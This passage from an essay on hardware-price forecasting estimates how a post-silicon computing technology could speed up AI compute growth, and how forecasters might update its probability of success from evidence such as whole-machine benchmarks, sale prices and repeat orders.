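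| 100-fold multiplier has a 5% chance, threefold 60% | 100 | 290 | 1,000 |

The median depends only on silicon's own gain, and the successor would affect it only if its probability exceeded 50%. If that probability fell below 5%, the successor would no longer affect the 95th percentile either, but it would still raise the mean by most of the original amount.

The last row matters most to anyone who uses the mean. Lowering the probability of the 100-fold multiplier from 15% to 5%, and shifting the difference to the threefold one, cuts the mean by 40%. No existing evidence could establish which probability is right, so a projection should show both.

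### How many years a price gain is worth

AI forecasters mostly want dates. If a quantity grows by a factor r each year, a one-time gain of g brings it forward by ln g / ln r years. The growth rate therefore decides how much a new machine matters:

| One-time price gain | Price halves every 2.5 years, budget fixed | Computation grows 1.5-fold a year | Computation grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
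| 3× | 4.0 years | 2.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 10× | 8.3 years | 5.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 100× | 16.6 years | 11.4 years | 2.9 years |

The last column is the current growth rate of computation used to train frontier language models. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, since training costs rise 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. A tenfold price cut today would let a developer reach a given amount of training computation only 1.4 years sooner.

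Spending cannot keep growing like that for long, since it would rise a thousandfold in 5.5 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers current growth technically feasible until about 2030 and describes disagreement about what happens after that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which the company's computation grows more slowly from about 2028.

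That paper assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computation. If computation is growing 1.5-fold a year in the 2040s and a successor to silicon cuts the price of computation by a further factor of ten over ten years, growth rises to 1.9-fold a year. Under the paper's assumption, progress that would have taken ten years would then take about 6.4.

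A successor can affect prices only once it is in use. With a ten-year delay, a product launched in 2026 would have no effect before 2036, so exotic hardware matters little to forecasts of the next few years and more to forecasts that reach mid-century. On the mixture's silicon path, where a 100-fold gain takes 25 years, a successor puts the 2050 price an average of 2.2 years ahead of silicon alone. That average includes an 80% chance of no change and a 3% chance of a 25-year lead.

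### What evidence should change the numbers

A forecaster can update the successor's 20% chance by asking how much likelier a piece of evidence is if the machine will succeed than if it won't. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by that ratio gives the new odds. The ratios below are guesses, listed in order of weight:

| Evidence | Ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| A whole machine beats current silicon on a standard task | 5 | 56% |
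| Sale prices give a lower cost per operation | 3 | 43% |
| Customers place repeat orders | 2 | 33% |
| A single device sets a record | 1.1 | 22% |

Whole-machine tests deserve the most weight because they include the memory, converters and cooling that have reduced many device-level gains. They help forecasters estimate both the chance of success and the size of the multiplier. The test has to compare the machine with a chip on sale at the time, at equal accuracy, on a task that buyers already run.

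Sale prices reflect the cost of manufacturing, which performance tests don't measure. But a start-up may sell its first machines at a loss, so a low price is better evidence of low manufacturing costs when the company maintains it over large volumes.

Repeat orders are good evidence that a machine is useful and that its software works. They are weaker evidence of the size of the gain, since a customer might keep buying a machine for one narrow job. Device records are the weakest evidence because laboratories have set them for decades in technologies that never reached volume production.

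The ratios should not be multiplied together, because a machine that does well in tests is also more likely to sell. A lack of passing results should also change the forecast. Suppose half of the machines that will succeed by 2050 would have passed a whole-machine test by 2035, compared with a tenth of those that won't. If no machine has passed by then, the 20% probability of success should fall to about 12%.
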